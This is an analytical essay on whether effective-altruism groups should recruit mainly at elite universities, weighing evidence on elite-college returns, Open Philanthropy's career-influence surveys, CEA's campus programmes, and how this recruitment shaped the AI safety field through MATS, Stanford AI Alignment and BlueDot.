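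These studies mostly measure a college's selectivity by its students' average test scores, which are only one way in which colleges differ. In an earlier draft, Dale and Krueger (1999) found that students who attended colleges with higher tuition did earn more later, and that the benefit of an elite college seemed larger for students from disadvantaged families. Bleemer and Rothstein's review of later research similarly found that studies disagree about whether more selective colleges do more for their students, but consistently find better results at colleges that spend more. In 2019 the Ivy League spent about $68,800 per student on teaching, roughly three times as much as the state flagships.

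*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (Mountjoy, 2025) looked at less selective universities, comparing applicants whom American public universities barely admitted with those they barely rejected. Getting into any university made more difference than getting into a more selective one.

### Applicants on the waiting list

But average earnings are a poor measure of influence. Very few graduates become senators or run large companies, so a college could double a student's chance of doing so without changing the average much. Chetty and colleagues therefore looked at the very top of the income scale, using tax records linked to the admissions files of several Ivy-Plus and public universities.

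Researchers compared applicants on Ivy-Plus waiting lists. These universities put about 10% of applicants on a waiting list and later admitted about 3% of those. By then a college is often filling particular gaps, such as too few students from one region or an orchestra that needs another player. If such accidents decide who gets in, the admitted and rejected applicants should be equally promising.

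To check this, the researchers looked at what other Ivy-Plus colleges had decided about the same applicants. Those whom one college admitted in the normal way had about a 50% chance of admission at another, while those it rejected outright had less than 10%. But applicants who got in from the waiting list were no more likely to have an offer from another, lower-ranked Ivy-Plus college than those who stayed on it, as they should have been if colleges were picking the best candidates from their waiting lists.

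The check could fail if colleges value different hidden strengths, such as mathematics at one and art at another. Rich applicants and alumni's children were also more likely to get in from the waiting list, but the results barely changed when the researchers left out both groups, as well as recruited athletes.

At age 25, the two groups were about equally likely to be in the top 1% of earners for their age. By 33, the admitted group was about five percentage points more likely to be in the top 1%. Few people in the data had reached 33, so the researchers also predicted later income from each person's employer or graduate school at 25. This gave a smaller but much more precise estimate of 2.5 percentage points.

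Many applicants who failed to get in from one waiting list went to another Ivy-Plus college, which makes the raw gap too small. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened to Ivy-Plus students if they had attended a highly selective public flagship, such as Berkeley or Michigan. The 2023 version of the paper gives these figures:

| Outcome | Ivy-Plus students, had they attended a flagship | Ivy-Plus students, actual |
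|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be in the top 1% of earners at 33 | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| At an elite graduate school at 28 | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| Working at a prestigious firm | 8.0% | 24.5% |

In the final version, published in 2026, Chetty and colleagues conclude that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1% by 50%, nearly doubles their chance of attending an elite graduate school, and almost triples their chance of working at a prestigious firm.

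Average income hardly changed, as Dale and Krueger had found. Chetty and colleagues also repeated the older method, comparing students with the same set of offers, and again found a clear effect at the top and little on average. The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because Dale and Krueger measured typical success rather than the exceptional success where Chetty and colleagues found an effect.

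Smarick thinks the result for prestigious firms is circular, because Chetty and colleagues identify those firms partly by how many Ivy-Plus graduates work there. The researchers had anticipated part of this objection, so when classifying a firm they excluded graduates of the student's own college and accounted for firms that attract people simply by paying well. Their list also overlaps with outside rankings of hospitals, research institutions and non-profits. But a firm can still count as prestigious because Ivy-Plus graduates like to hire one another. The finding on top incomes is the safest of the three because it does not depend on how prestige is defined.

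Even that finding is about income at age 33, while CEA was looking for future politicians, scientists and philanthropists. Senators are too rare for a study like this to analyze. The data also leave out almost all international students, who are an important part of the intake at the universities CEA chose.

### How rich families get an advantage

Family income, as well as promise, affects who gets into elite universities. Children from the richest 1% of families, with incomes above about $611,000, are more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with similar test scores. Two thirds of the gap arises because the colleges admit rich applicants at higher rates. The rest comes from differences in who applies and who accepts an offer. Flagship public universities give rich applicants no such advantage.

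Chetty and colleagues traced the advantage in admissions to three causes. Preference for the children of alumni accounts for almost half, higher ratings for things like leadership and extracurricular activities for about 30%, and the recruitment of athletes for about a quarter. Applicants from private, non-religious schools were twice as likely to get in as applicants with similar scores from public schools in well-off areas, mainly because colleges gave them better non-academic ratings. Conversable Economist's *How Selective Universities Can Increase Socioeconomic Diversity* (2026) points out that universities rely on donations, so it is unsurprising that they favour families who may give.

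Chetty and colleagues found that alumni's children, athletes and students with high non-academic ratings do no better after college than other applicants, and sometimes do worse, after adjusting for which college they attended. Test scores and academic ratings do predict success. Applicants with high academic ratings were 3.6 percentage points more likely to reach the top 1% of earners.

The best-connected students on an Ivy-Plus campus don't seem to rise further in their careers than their classmates. This weakens the argument that EA should recruit at elite universities because students there come from advantaged families, though the study doesn't cover how much the best-connected will inherit and could give away. An organiser with little time would do better to look for the academically strongest students.

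Chetty and colleagues' study also strengthens the case for looking beyond elite universities. It found that Ivy-Plus colleges turned down many applicants from low- and middle-income families who had excellent prospects. Those students often went to flagship public universities instead.

### What a recruiter needs to know

In the 2023 version, Chetty and colleagues estimated that the universities caused about 60% of the gap between Ivy-Plus and flagship students in how often they reached the top 1% of earners or an elite graduate school, and that selection explained the other 40%.

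Attending an Ivy-Plus college raises a student's chance of getting into an elite graduate school from 6.2% to 11.7%, and a sixth-former choosing between offers should care about this near-doubling. An organiser deciding where to recruit should care about the full gap between Ivy-Plus and flagship students, which also includes differences between the students themselves. If the increase from attending is only 60% of that gap, about 2.5% of actual flagship students get into an elite graduate school. An organiser who meets students at random is then nearly five times as likely to meet a future elite graduate student on an Ivy-Plus campus as on a flagship one.

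Texas is an extreme case. Chetty and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that students with offers from the same set of Texan public universities did about equally well wherever they enrolled. If Austin's graduates do better than those of other Texan public universities, that is probably because they were stronger students when they arrived. This could matter to a family deciding whether to pay Austin's fees, but it gives an organiser looking for strong students no reason to avoid Austin.

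The causes of elite graduates' influence matter more for judging fairness. If Harvard creates much of its graduates' advantage and favours rich children in admissions, then extra support from EA adds to an advantage that was already partly undeserved.

CEA defends the list by claiming that these graduates become unusually influential, which fits the evidence well. Zabel's claim that these universities have an unmatched density of gifted people may also be true, but their graduates' success makes that density look higher than it is, since more than half of the graduates' lead over flagship graduates seems to come from where they studied.

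Recruiters have some reason to care why elite graduates have more influence, because EA groups try to change what students do next. Part of the Ivy-Plus advantage seems to come through first jobs. AEI's article cites research showing that recent graduates of top colleges are especially common at firms such as McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the *New York Times*, and describes such jobs as the first rung of a ladder. A student who turns down McKinsey to join a small charity may do more good straight away, but may also give up some of the future influence that made the student worth recruiting. CEA's counts of Nobel laureates and politicians cover people who mostly followed the usual career paths.

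The advantage could also shrink. The same article mentions reports, so far only anecdotal, that some employers have stopped preferring elite graduates. A student who joins an EA group in 2026 may not compete for a senior post until the 2050s. If employers no longer care about a famous university's name by then, the student will have lost that part of the advantage but should keep any part that comes from ability.

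### Politics, business and research

The case for recruiting at a short list of universities is strongest when the aim is to influence national government. In Britain, Oxford and Cambridge educated two thirds of the civil servants who run departments and three quarters of senior judges. Few other strategies would reach so many future officials with so little effort. The same list would be nearly useless for reaching trade union leaders, and it would miss the people who run most American states.

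The concentration is weaker in business. Nearly nine in ten Fortune 500 chief executives did not attend an Ivy-Plus college, and four in five founders of the most valuable companies took their first degree outside the top ten American universities. British companies are more international. Holt-White and colleagues found that 53% of chief executives of the hundred largest listed companies had been educated abroad. An individual elite student is still more likely than other students to reach such a position. But a movement looking for its next major donor would miss most of the candidates if it relied on campus groups at a dozen universities, and it could approach founders directly after they had succeeded.

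The concentration of leading technical researchers at elite universities varies by subject and career stage. In mathematics, the count of Fields medallists suggests that a list of American universities will miss almost all of the most exceptional mathematicians as undergraduates. Computer scientists are more concentrated, especially later in their training. Six of the 32 Turing Award winners (19%) took their first degree at a top-ten American university, and 28% took their doctorate at one. A group that hopes to reach future researchers may therefore gain more from being at a famous university if it serves doctoral students rather than undergraduates. CEA's 2024 targets centre on the introductory course, which reaches people much earlier, when the best future researchers are still spread around the world.

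## What the support for top universities produced

There is much less evidence on EA student groups than on elite graduates in general. It comes mainly from surveys in which people in the movement recall what influenced them, and from CEA's own reports on its programmes. Supporters of a short list of universities can most easily cite a survey Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020. Its figures are striking, but most of the influence they record came before top universities received much extra support.

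### Whom Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the survey to find out what had led people into longtermist work. Many respondents worked on risks from advanced AI, on preventing engineered or natural pandemics, or on building the movement. Rose says in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was meant to help Open Philanthropy decide which grants would bring in more such people.

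The survey was open only to people Open Philanthropy invited. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people with unusually valuable careers ahead of them. Advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being barred from the field. To learn about recent influences, Open Philanthropy also looked for people whom it or its advisers had come to rate much more highly since mid-2017. Zabel then adjusted the list of invitees using her own judgement and other people's opinions.

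Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) answered, and each was paid $200. Rose guessed that the questions took them about three hours. So few people declined that their absence hardly affects the results, but the results depend heavily on whom the advisers knew.

Respondents rated 34 possible influences, such as organisations, books and websites, with local and student groups counted together as one of the 34. Rose turned each rating into "impact points":

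| Answer | Points if it helped | Points if it hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 1 | −1 |
| Moderately (no qualifier) | 3 | −3 |
| A lot (at most three influences each) | 10 | −10 |

If someone rated the same influence twice, Rose averaged the ratings. One person who said a group had helped a lot counted as much as ten who said it had helped slightly.

Rose also calculated a weighted version. Advisers gave each respondent a number for the expected value of their career, so that one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with a weight of 50. The weighted share of a group is then:

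sum of (points × respondent's weight) for that group ÷ the same sum for all groups

Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger, so a handful of people could greatly change the weighted results. Rose stressed that the weights were guesses.

### Which groups got the credit

Of the 217 respondents, 155 had had some contact with a local group, and together they mentioned 66 groups. For this part of the analysis, Open Philanthropy also read people's written answers and changed eight ratings that didn't match them. The four rows in the table overlap. Oxford's group, for example, belongs in all of them.

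| Groups | Share of all groups' impact points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Rose identified the top 15 universities by averaging two world rankings. Berkeley just missed the list, and including it would have raised the weighted share from 61% to 65%.

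Subtracting one row from another shows that the other eleven top universities had only 12% of the points between them, or 8% after weighting. They averaged about 1% each, compared with 11% for the four leaders, so being a top university evidently did not guarantee strong results. Rose thought the gap might mean that groups at universities such as Princeton and MIT could achieve much more, which is the argument for sending organisers there.

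Universities outside the top 15 had 8% of the unweighted points but 15% of the weighted ones, nearly twice the eleven's share. Berkeley accounts for about four of those 15 percentage points. A funder who looked only at the top 15 would therefore have missed some of the people Open Philanthropy's advisers rated most highly. But there are far more universities outside the top 15 than in it, so these figures don't show that a typical one is a good place for a group.

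Groups of all kinds also received a modest share of all impact points, since no influence on the list of 34 received more than 10%. The groups at the four leading universities therefore can't have received much more than 5%. But when respondents described in their own words what had mattered most to them, they mentioned EA groups more often than anything else on the list. People's answers depended on how Rose asked. For example, in a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth left an influence out of their own account in favour of another, then chose it from the list as one of their most important. Rose recommended treating the different measures about equally, and all of them with some suspicion.

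### Why the leading groups may look better than they were

Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about, and Zabel had attended Stanford's group as a student. Rose expected to have missed many people doing valuable work because the advisers didn't know them. If the advisers already knew many former members of the Oxford and Stanford groups, a newer member of those groups would have had a better chance of an invitation than an equally promising student from Ohio State.

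The four leading universities also had some of the oldest groups. Several other top universities had no group until 2016 or later, and most of the influence in the survey probably dates from 2015 to 2018. Weighting adds to the older groups' advantage, because advisers tended to give higher weights to people who had been in the field longer and so had had more time to do impressive things. Those people could only have joined the groups that existed at the time.

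A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said that organising had drawn them further into EA. That is a real benefit, but each group has room for a limited number of organisers, and someone keen enough to start one may well have become involved in EA another way.

The points are not adjusted for cost or size. The four leading universities averaged about ten times as many points each as the other eleven. If organisers had also put in ten times as many years of work at each of the four, a year of work would have earned about the same number of points at either kind of university. The points also leave out people whom a group put off, including the sceptical students critics worry about losing, because they would rarely have gone on to a career that earned them an invitation.

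MIT's figures are the best reason to doubt that impact points measure a group's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. According to Open Philanthropy, about 7% of respondents had taken their first degree at MIT, against 8% at Oxford and 8% at Cambridge. But MIT had only about 4,500 undergraduates, while Oxford and Cambridge had about 12,000 each, so an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one at Oxford or Cambridge. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were closer to Oxford's.

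The universities with the leading student groups did not have the highest rates, as they should have if strong groups were the main reason people went into this work. MIT and Yale students evidently entered it by other routes as well. They may have read about the ideas online, joined a group elsewhere as graduate students, or had technical skills that made them especially attractive to the advisers. Although 7% of respondents is only about 15 people, the gap is larger than chance alone would probably produce.

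Despite these problems, the survey still suggests that the four groups were important. Many people whom the funder regarded as promising credited them, and only a very large bias could explain a tenfold gap. But the survey took place a year before CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme, and CEA had begun paying local organisers only in 2018, so it mostly measured groups that grew up without intensive support. The results are some evidence that Oxford and Stanford were good places for a group, but they provide little evidence about what a second or third paid organiser would have added.

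### Why so many respondents came from top universities

About 44% of Open Philanthropy's respondents took their first degree at a top-15 university, compared with about 15% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey, which was open to anyone in the movement. Including postgraduate study would raise Open Philanthropy's figure to 61%, but first degrees are the better measure because some people went to Oxford as graduates when two of the movement's research institutes were there.

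The gap comes mainly from the thirteen universities other than Oxford and Cambridge. They account for roughly 28% of Open Philanthropy's respondents and 7% of answers about first degrees in Rethink Charity's report on the 2019 EA Survey, a fourfold difference. Oxford and Cambridge account for about 16% and 7.7%, a twofold difference. Their share was similarly low, at 8.7%, in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which counted people who had attended either university at any stage.

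Open Philanthropy looked for the most promising people in the movement, and graduates of top universities were about three times as common among them as among members in general. Someone who favours the short list would expect this, on the view that a recruit from Harvard is more likely than one from elsewhere to do something important.

Other explanations are possible. Rose noticed that Oxford and Cambridge led other universities by much more in the 2019 EA Survey than in Open Philanthropy's survey, and presumed that this was because Open Philanthropy's survey was selective, focused on longtermists or reflected whom Open Philanthropy happened to know. Any of these could also have raised that survey's overall share from the top 15 universities. The type of work respondents did, for example, could explain part of the gap. About 39% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had a doctorate or were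 studying for one, compared with 16% in the 2019 EA Survey, and people who go on to doctorates may be more likely to have started at a famous university. A preference for scientists explains less, because both surveys had similar proportions of people with scientific and technical degrees.

The advisers' weights offer a rough test for favouritism. If advisers had readily recommended anyone with a famous degree and demanded more of everyone else, the graduates of less famous universities whom they recommended should have had better prospects on average. But graduates of the top 15 made up 44% of respondents whether or not Rose applied the weights, so the two groups had the same average weight. This is mildly reassuring about bias against people the advisers knew, but it doesn't test for bias against people they had never met. The weights themselves could also be biased, because the advisers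 who set them had seen everyone's CV.

The equal weights are also a problem for supporters of the short list. By the funder's own estimate, graduates of top universities who met the standard for an invitation did not have more valuable careers than others who met it. A degree from a top university may still have made people more likely to meet that standard, or made an adviser more likely to notice them when they did.

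Neither EA survey used a random sample of the movement, and the 2019 one mostly reached people who followed EA newsletters and websites. One reader of the 2019 results wanted the same analysis for only the most committed members, which would have been a fairer comparison because Open Philanthropy's respondents were much more engaged than average. If highly engaged members were already disproportionately from top universities, a large part of the gap between 44% and 15% would reflect who becomes committed rather than who succeeds.

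### The survey of 2023

Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people. Asya Bergal, who works on its grants for bringing people into the field, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Respondents again listed the four most important influences on their careers without seeing any suggestions. They named university groups most often (82 people, or 25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the movement's main conferences (12%).

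According to Bergal, these answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when CEA was paying organisers at the focus universities and then hiring Campus Specialists. They are good evidence that student groups in general continued to matter, but the published results don't divide the 82 people by university, so they can't show whether the groups with extra support did better than others. The 2020 report presented answers to the same question as shares of everything people had listed, not as shares of respondents, so it is also hard to say whether groups had become more important since.

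Bergal warned of much the same biases as before. Open Philanthropy found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, and all the respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was asking.

The survey may also have come too early. Rose had found that people often took two to four years after first hearing of EA to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. A student who joined a group in autumn 2021, when the Campus Specialist programme began, would typically have come to an adviser's attention between 2023 and 2025. A new survey in 2026 or 2027 would include many more of these students.

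### Stanford's group, 2015 to 2025

The history of a single group avoids some of these problems, because the university stays the same while the support changes. Stanford's group had one active member for a few years after its leaders moved away in 2016. The Centre for Effective Altruism later named Stanford's group as it was in 2020, and Cambridge's as it was in 2021, as the standard its pilot universities should match. In early 2022, organisers at Stanford were running residencies for organisers from other campuses.

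CEA (2026) lists reviving several groups at pilot universities, including Stanford's, among its achievements for 2025. Stanford's group must therefore have declined again in the few years since it was a model for other groups.

Organisers clearly mattered a great deal at Stanford, but it is harder to say whether paying them made a difference. CEA began giving grants to organisers in 2018, before the group recovered in 2020, but an energetic volunteer could also have rebuilt it. The second decline came after Stanford had been on CEA's list of focus universities, with 1.3 full-time-equivalent organisers in November 2021.

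These swings change how much an organiser at a top university is worth. Suppose a group recruits eight highly engaged people a year when it is doing well and nobody when it has lapsed. If it lapses for half of each decade, it averages four a year, so a funder who judged it by a good year would expect twice as many recruits as it delivers. Student leaders at any university graduate every few years, so an adviser who makes sure someone competent takes over may achieve more than one who helps a thriving group grow.

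### Why CEA ended the Campus Specialist programme

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) hired Campus Specialists for terms of at least two years, but it ended the programme in 2022, before any of them could have completed a term. CEA gave feedback from organisers as one reason for the decision. In January 2022 it had surveyed full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, as well as organisers from less developed groups at focus universities who had attended one of its events. Both sets of organisers rated the usefulness of various kinds of support from 1 to 7.

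| Organisers | Average rating of CEA's support | Average rating of other organisations' support |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| From earlier-stage groups at focus universities | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Other support included retreats, an online course run from Cambridge, residencies at Stanford, and advice from funders such as Zabel and Buck Shlegeris. Organisers found calls with people outside CEA more useful than calls with its staff. They generally valued retreats, and earlier-stage groups preferred retreats that were longer or had a narrow purpose.

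CEA pointed out that the comparison was slightly unfair to it. For the full-time organisers, it had divided its own work into 13 items and everyone else's into eight, and had included events not meant for those organisers. Splitting support into small pieces may have lowered CEA's average. But people answering CEA's survey also had some reason to rate it generously. The gap is modest either way, and CEA described its own help as good but not excellent.

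The ratings are weak evidence against concentrating on top universities, because the support that organisers preferred was just as concentrated. If anything, they show how much help these campuses had. An organiser at Stanford or Oxford in 2022 could turn to at least half a dozen organisations besides CEA. Earlier-stage groups gave higher scores to help from every source, which fits the argument that support does more where there is less of it. CEA drew a similar conclusion, though it had found those organisers at its own event, whose attendees were likely to welcome its help.

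CEA had built the programme partly because group leaders said they wanted a manager and a stable career, but weekly calls with a remote manager were less useful than it had hoped. Focus universities' requests for basic help more than tripled in a year, so the team hired constantly and had no time for experiments. Hiring someone for a campus centre took six months. CEA thought the person supporting campus centres should probably have built an outstanding one, and few people had done so yet. It also worried that its presence had discouraged other organisations from trying their own ideas at these universities.

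CEA's work elsewhere was going better. The accelerator for new university groups had supported 32 groups over six months, and users rated it 9.1 out of 10 on average. A similar measure of satisfaction among city and national organisers had risen from +28 to +65. These ratings explain why an overstretched team chose to keep that work and hand over the rest. They don't prove that CEA did more good there, because different people were rating different services on different scales.

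CEA thought the programme had by then produced at least ten part-time organisers at top universities who would not otherwise have been organising. If they worked half-time, that would be equivalent to five full-time people, compared with a total of about 17 across all focus universities in November 2021. CEA had also helped to start several groups and to keep others going while their leaders changed. In roughly the second half of 2021, it assessed over 50 funding applications, and 125 people attended its retreats.

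All of these are steps towards recruiting people, and none shows how many were recruited. CEA had begun comparing its intensive and lighter programmes, but the closing announcement gave no result from that comparison, which would have been the most useful figure to include. Focus universities received about half of the groups team's attention, so to do as well for the attention they received, they would have had to produce about as many additional highly engaged people as all the team's other groups together.

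### The pilot universities so far

CEA's new programme, which began in 2024, has clearer targets. Each of the ten groups should reach the levels in the table by June 2027.

| Measure | Target for each group | Results CEA has reported |
|---|---|---|
| New highly engaged people a year | 8 or more | No figures by campus for 2025 |
| Students completing the introductory course | 50 or more | At least 20 sign-ups at almost every group in autumn 2024 |
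| Members attending conferences | 15–20 | No figures by campus for 2025 |
| Changes of leadership | A documented handover | Several groups revived in 2025, including Stanford's |

In 2021 CEA had said that top campuses were already producing eight to ten highly engaged people a year. Its first target, set three years later, was for ten of the best-known universities to manage eight or more by 2027. Either the groups had shrunk, or the earlier figure described only the strongest groups in their best years. Stanford's second decline supports the first explanation. Bergal and Zabel guessed that a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one, which supports the second.

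In autumn 2024, sign-ups for the introductory course were higher than the year before at most of the ten groups, while engagement with CEA's programmes as a whole had been falling moderately. But some students drop out, so 20 sign-ups lead to fewer than 20 completions, far short of 50. When CEA asked organisers how likely they were to recommend the pilot's training, they gave it 9.6, compared with 9.1 for the ordinary version, which was open to groups anywhere. The extra attention therefore made organisers only slightly happier than a much cheaper service did.

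The revivals in 2025 are the most concrete result. They also show that several groups had fallen into a poor state at universities CEA had chosen for their promise, all but one of which had been among the best staffed in 2021. CEA presumably deserves some credit for restarting these groups, though new leaders might have appeared anyway. A useful comparison would be how many groups at similar universities outside the pilot, such as Princeton or Brown, restarted in the same year.

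CEA as a whole had 20–25% more people at each level of involvement in 2025, with almost no increase in comparable spending. The pilot contributed few of these people, so this growth is not a useful test of the pilot. CEA acknowledged that it still needed better ways to measure its cost-effectiveness, and in January 2026 it hired a director to work on them. Its goal for 2026 was 10–15% growth at each level across all its programmes.

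### The comparison that would settle it

To measure what the extra support added at the ten universities, CEA would need to compare them with similar universities that did not receive it. Even a complete count of recruits at the ten would not be enough. To choose between a short list of universities and a long one, CEA would also need to make the same comparison among less selective universities.

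An invented example shows why both comparisons matter.

| Highly engaged people per campus per year (invented) | Ordinary support | Extra support | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Large state university | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The extra support adds three recruits a year at both the elite university and the state university, so if the recruits are equally valuable, it makes no difference where the next organiser goes. A funder who saw only the totals would send every organiser to the elite university, because with the support it produces more than twice as many recruits.

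CEA could measure these gains by randomly choosing which universities get extra support. It would select, say, 20 elite universities and 20 large state universities where it would be willing to work, and pair them by size, selectivity and the age and strength of any existing group. One university in each pair would get extra support, and the other would get what CEA offers everyone. CEA can't support all of them intensively anyway, so this wouldn't deny anyone help it could otherwise have given.

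It would then need to follow all students who entered these universities, or a random sample of them, not just those who joined the group. Otherwise it would miss students who found EA through a book or a website, as many at MIT seem to have done, and would credit the group with people who would have come to EA anyway. Several years later, assessors could judge what each person was doing without knowing where that person had studied. They should also record how many students had come to dislike the movement.

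Forty universities might be just enough. Suppose that support truly adds three people a year at each elite university but only one at each state university, raising the number there from one to two. In one year, the ten supported elite universities would gain 20 more people than the ten supported state universities, but chance would typically move that figure by about 13 in either direction. After four years, the difference would be 80 and the typical error about 27, which is clear enough to act on. Real groups vary more than this calculation allows, as Stanford's did, so a careful funder would want more campuses or more time.

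A cheaper version could use existing records. Open Philanthropy did not offer funding to 31 of the first 78 organisers it evaluated for the University Organizer Fellowship, and some must have come close. Comparing the universities of those who narrowly missed funding with those of organisers who narrowly got it would use the same idea as the studies of students on college waiting lists. The sample would be small, and some unsuccessful applicants will have organised without pay or found money elsewhere. But the organisers applied in 2022, so the students they might have recruited are now old enough to have started their careers.

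## How the strategy shaped who works in AI safety

AI safety is a small enough field that student groups could have changed who works in it. *Field Building Analysis* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, and its estimated growth rates imply fewer than 400 in 2020. A few dozen recruits from one campus would have been a noticeable share of the field in 2020.

Several of the universities that CEA favoured became early sources of recruits for AI safety, so the field may have drawn on too few kinds of people. But AI companies also hire heavily from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT for work unrelated to safety, so a large share of graduates from these universities in AI safety could be due to effective altruism or to ordinary hiring patterns in computer science.

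### From a Stanford class to a training programme

At Stanford, professors as well as students helped start the route into AI safety. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, agreed to help develop a first-year class on preventing human extinction, working with the epidemiologist Steve Luby. According to a July 2023 Washington Post story, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about the chance that AI would become as smart as people and destroy humanity.

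Stanford's EA group was nearly inactive at the time, so it probably had little to do with starting the class. Students mattered more in the next step, when MBA students worked with the two professors to set up a summer programme. Open Philanthropy gave the professors more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which supports student research and holds an annual conference.

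In autumn 2021 SERI piloted a programme to train AI safety researchers, later known as MATS, which ozhang, evhub and Victor W (2021) announced in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. Participants spent two months on a research project under an experienced mentor. Open Philanthropy first gave $195,000 for the programme, then about $1.01 million for the second cohort (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*) and about $2.05 million for the third.

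The ARM Fund, which also supported the second cohort, noted that the cohort's organisers, Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, had already worked on SERI's hackathons and summer research programmes. MATS is probably the best example of a favoured campus producing something that people elsewhere could use. Warlop and Zhang gained their experience at Stanford, and the programme they ran connected its participants with researchers in Berkeley. MATS is now independent, and its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, has a doctorate in physics from the University of Queensland, although he also once did research for SERI.

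CEA's list of focus universities contributed little to MATS. MATS's trial, which Open Philanthropy funded, took place in the same autumn that CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme.

By 2026 MATS had 527 alumni. MATS (2026) reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. That figure may be too high if it comes from the MATS alumni survey, because MATS's analysis of its selection process warns that the survey attracts its more successful alumni (MATS, 2026). An earlier survey had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes (MATS, 2024).

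### Why Stanford's AI group left effective altruism

Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford AI Alignment, came to AI safety through the EA group. He had been more concerned with animal welfare, and at first he found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. By 2022 he had changed his mind, and he now researches technical questions in AI governance. The group clearly introduced him to the subject, but AI was also advancing quickly at the time, and he might have changed his mind without the group.

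Mukobi explained in *The Tree of Life* that Stanford's EA organisers decided in spring 2022 to move their AI work into a separate group. When they advertised a speaker on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) through campus email lists, many students they had never met came. Some had heard of the introductory EA fellowship but decided not to apply. Some existing members felt that the EA group had no room for causes other than AI.

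The EA group had therefore been missing suitable students on its own campus, and expanding to more universities would not have solved that. Mukobi thought that people could work on AI alignment without an "EA mindset", and that effective altruism put off some who would be good at the work. He still wanted to select for altruism and responsibility, partly because the same training could help people make AI more powerful.

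Mukobi's plan was to invite as many students as possible to an introductory session with free food and books, then offer them a reading group. Organisers would promote the most promising participants to "core members" and meet them regularly until they found a job in the field. He estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could support 16 people in reading groups and five core members.

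He also considered the objection that the field needs a few exceptional people rather than many good ones. He replied that many exceptional students never hear about AI alignment, so a group that reaches more students will find more of them. Critics of CEA's short list make much the same argument for reaching more universities.

Mukobi took many of his ideas from Michael Chen of the EA group at Georgia Tech and Alexander Davies of the Harvard AI Safety Team. Mukobi's own campus was among the best supported in the movement, while Georgia Tech was on neither of CEA's lists.

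But the plan also shows how EA's concentration could carry over into AI safety. Mukobi probably would not have recommended it to a newer community without an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers, so universities where EA was already strong had a head start.

### Cambridge's online course

Cambridge's main contribution was AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course of readings and weekly discussions about the risks of advanced AI. People from the EA group there started the course in 2021 and later set up a separate organisation, BlueDot Impact, to run it.

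Other groups adopted the curriculum, which an OpenAI researcher had written. Stanford's EA group used it for a reading group in spring 2022, and Mukobi planned to put nearly every new participant through its technical or governance version. *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of people who took BlueDot's course in 2022 went on to work full-time in AI safety. Some of them were probably already planning to, and without a comparison with similar people who didn't take the course, the figure can't show how many careers the course changed.

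An online course can also reach students whose universities have no group. In this case, support for a group at one elite university helped create an alternative to recruiting on elite campuses.

### The Washington Post's story and its critics

AI safety groups appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in the year and a half to mid-2023. The Post described wealthy technology donors "recruiting an army of elite college students". Many of the groups' leaders were on Open Philanthropy's new fellowship. The campuses the Post named included Harvard, MIT and Columbia, but also Georgia Tech and New York University, neither of which CEA had ever listed.

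The $80,000 a year that the story reported for student leaders was the top full-time rate, and most of them worked part-time. The story also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work on the dangers of AI, but that sum included think tanks, research grants, prizes and YouTube channels. The University Organizer Fellowship had given out about $7.6 million by 2025, less than 2% of that amount.

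Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's work on ethical AI, told the Post that the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. The investor Marc Andreessen worried instead that such fears would slow down the technology.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response, but has the same root cause as the risks his organisation worked on, which is that AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. He said the more speculative risks were getting too little attention from others, and compared them to pandemics, which had also seemed theoretical before the coronavirus.

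Gebru objects to what the students were learning to worry about, and her objection would apply equally to groups at Ohio State. But if AI safety groups are teaching future leaders to neglect present harms, they do more damage at Harvard and Stanford.

### Comparing AI safety with the rest of AI

Finding out whether EA groups made AI safety more dependent on a few universities would require comparing people who work in AI safety with other machine learning researchers of similar age and seniority. If 40% of each population had studied at CEA's focus universities, those universities' prominence in AI safety would need no explanation specific to the field. If the share were 40% in AI safety and 25% among the other researchers, EA recruitment would be one plausible reason for the gap.

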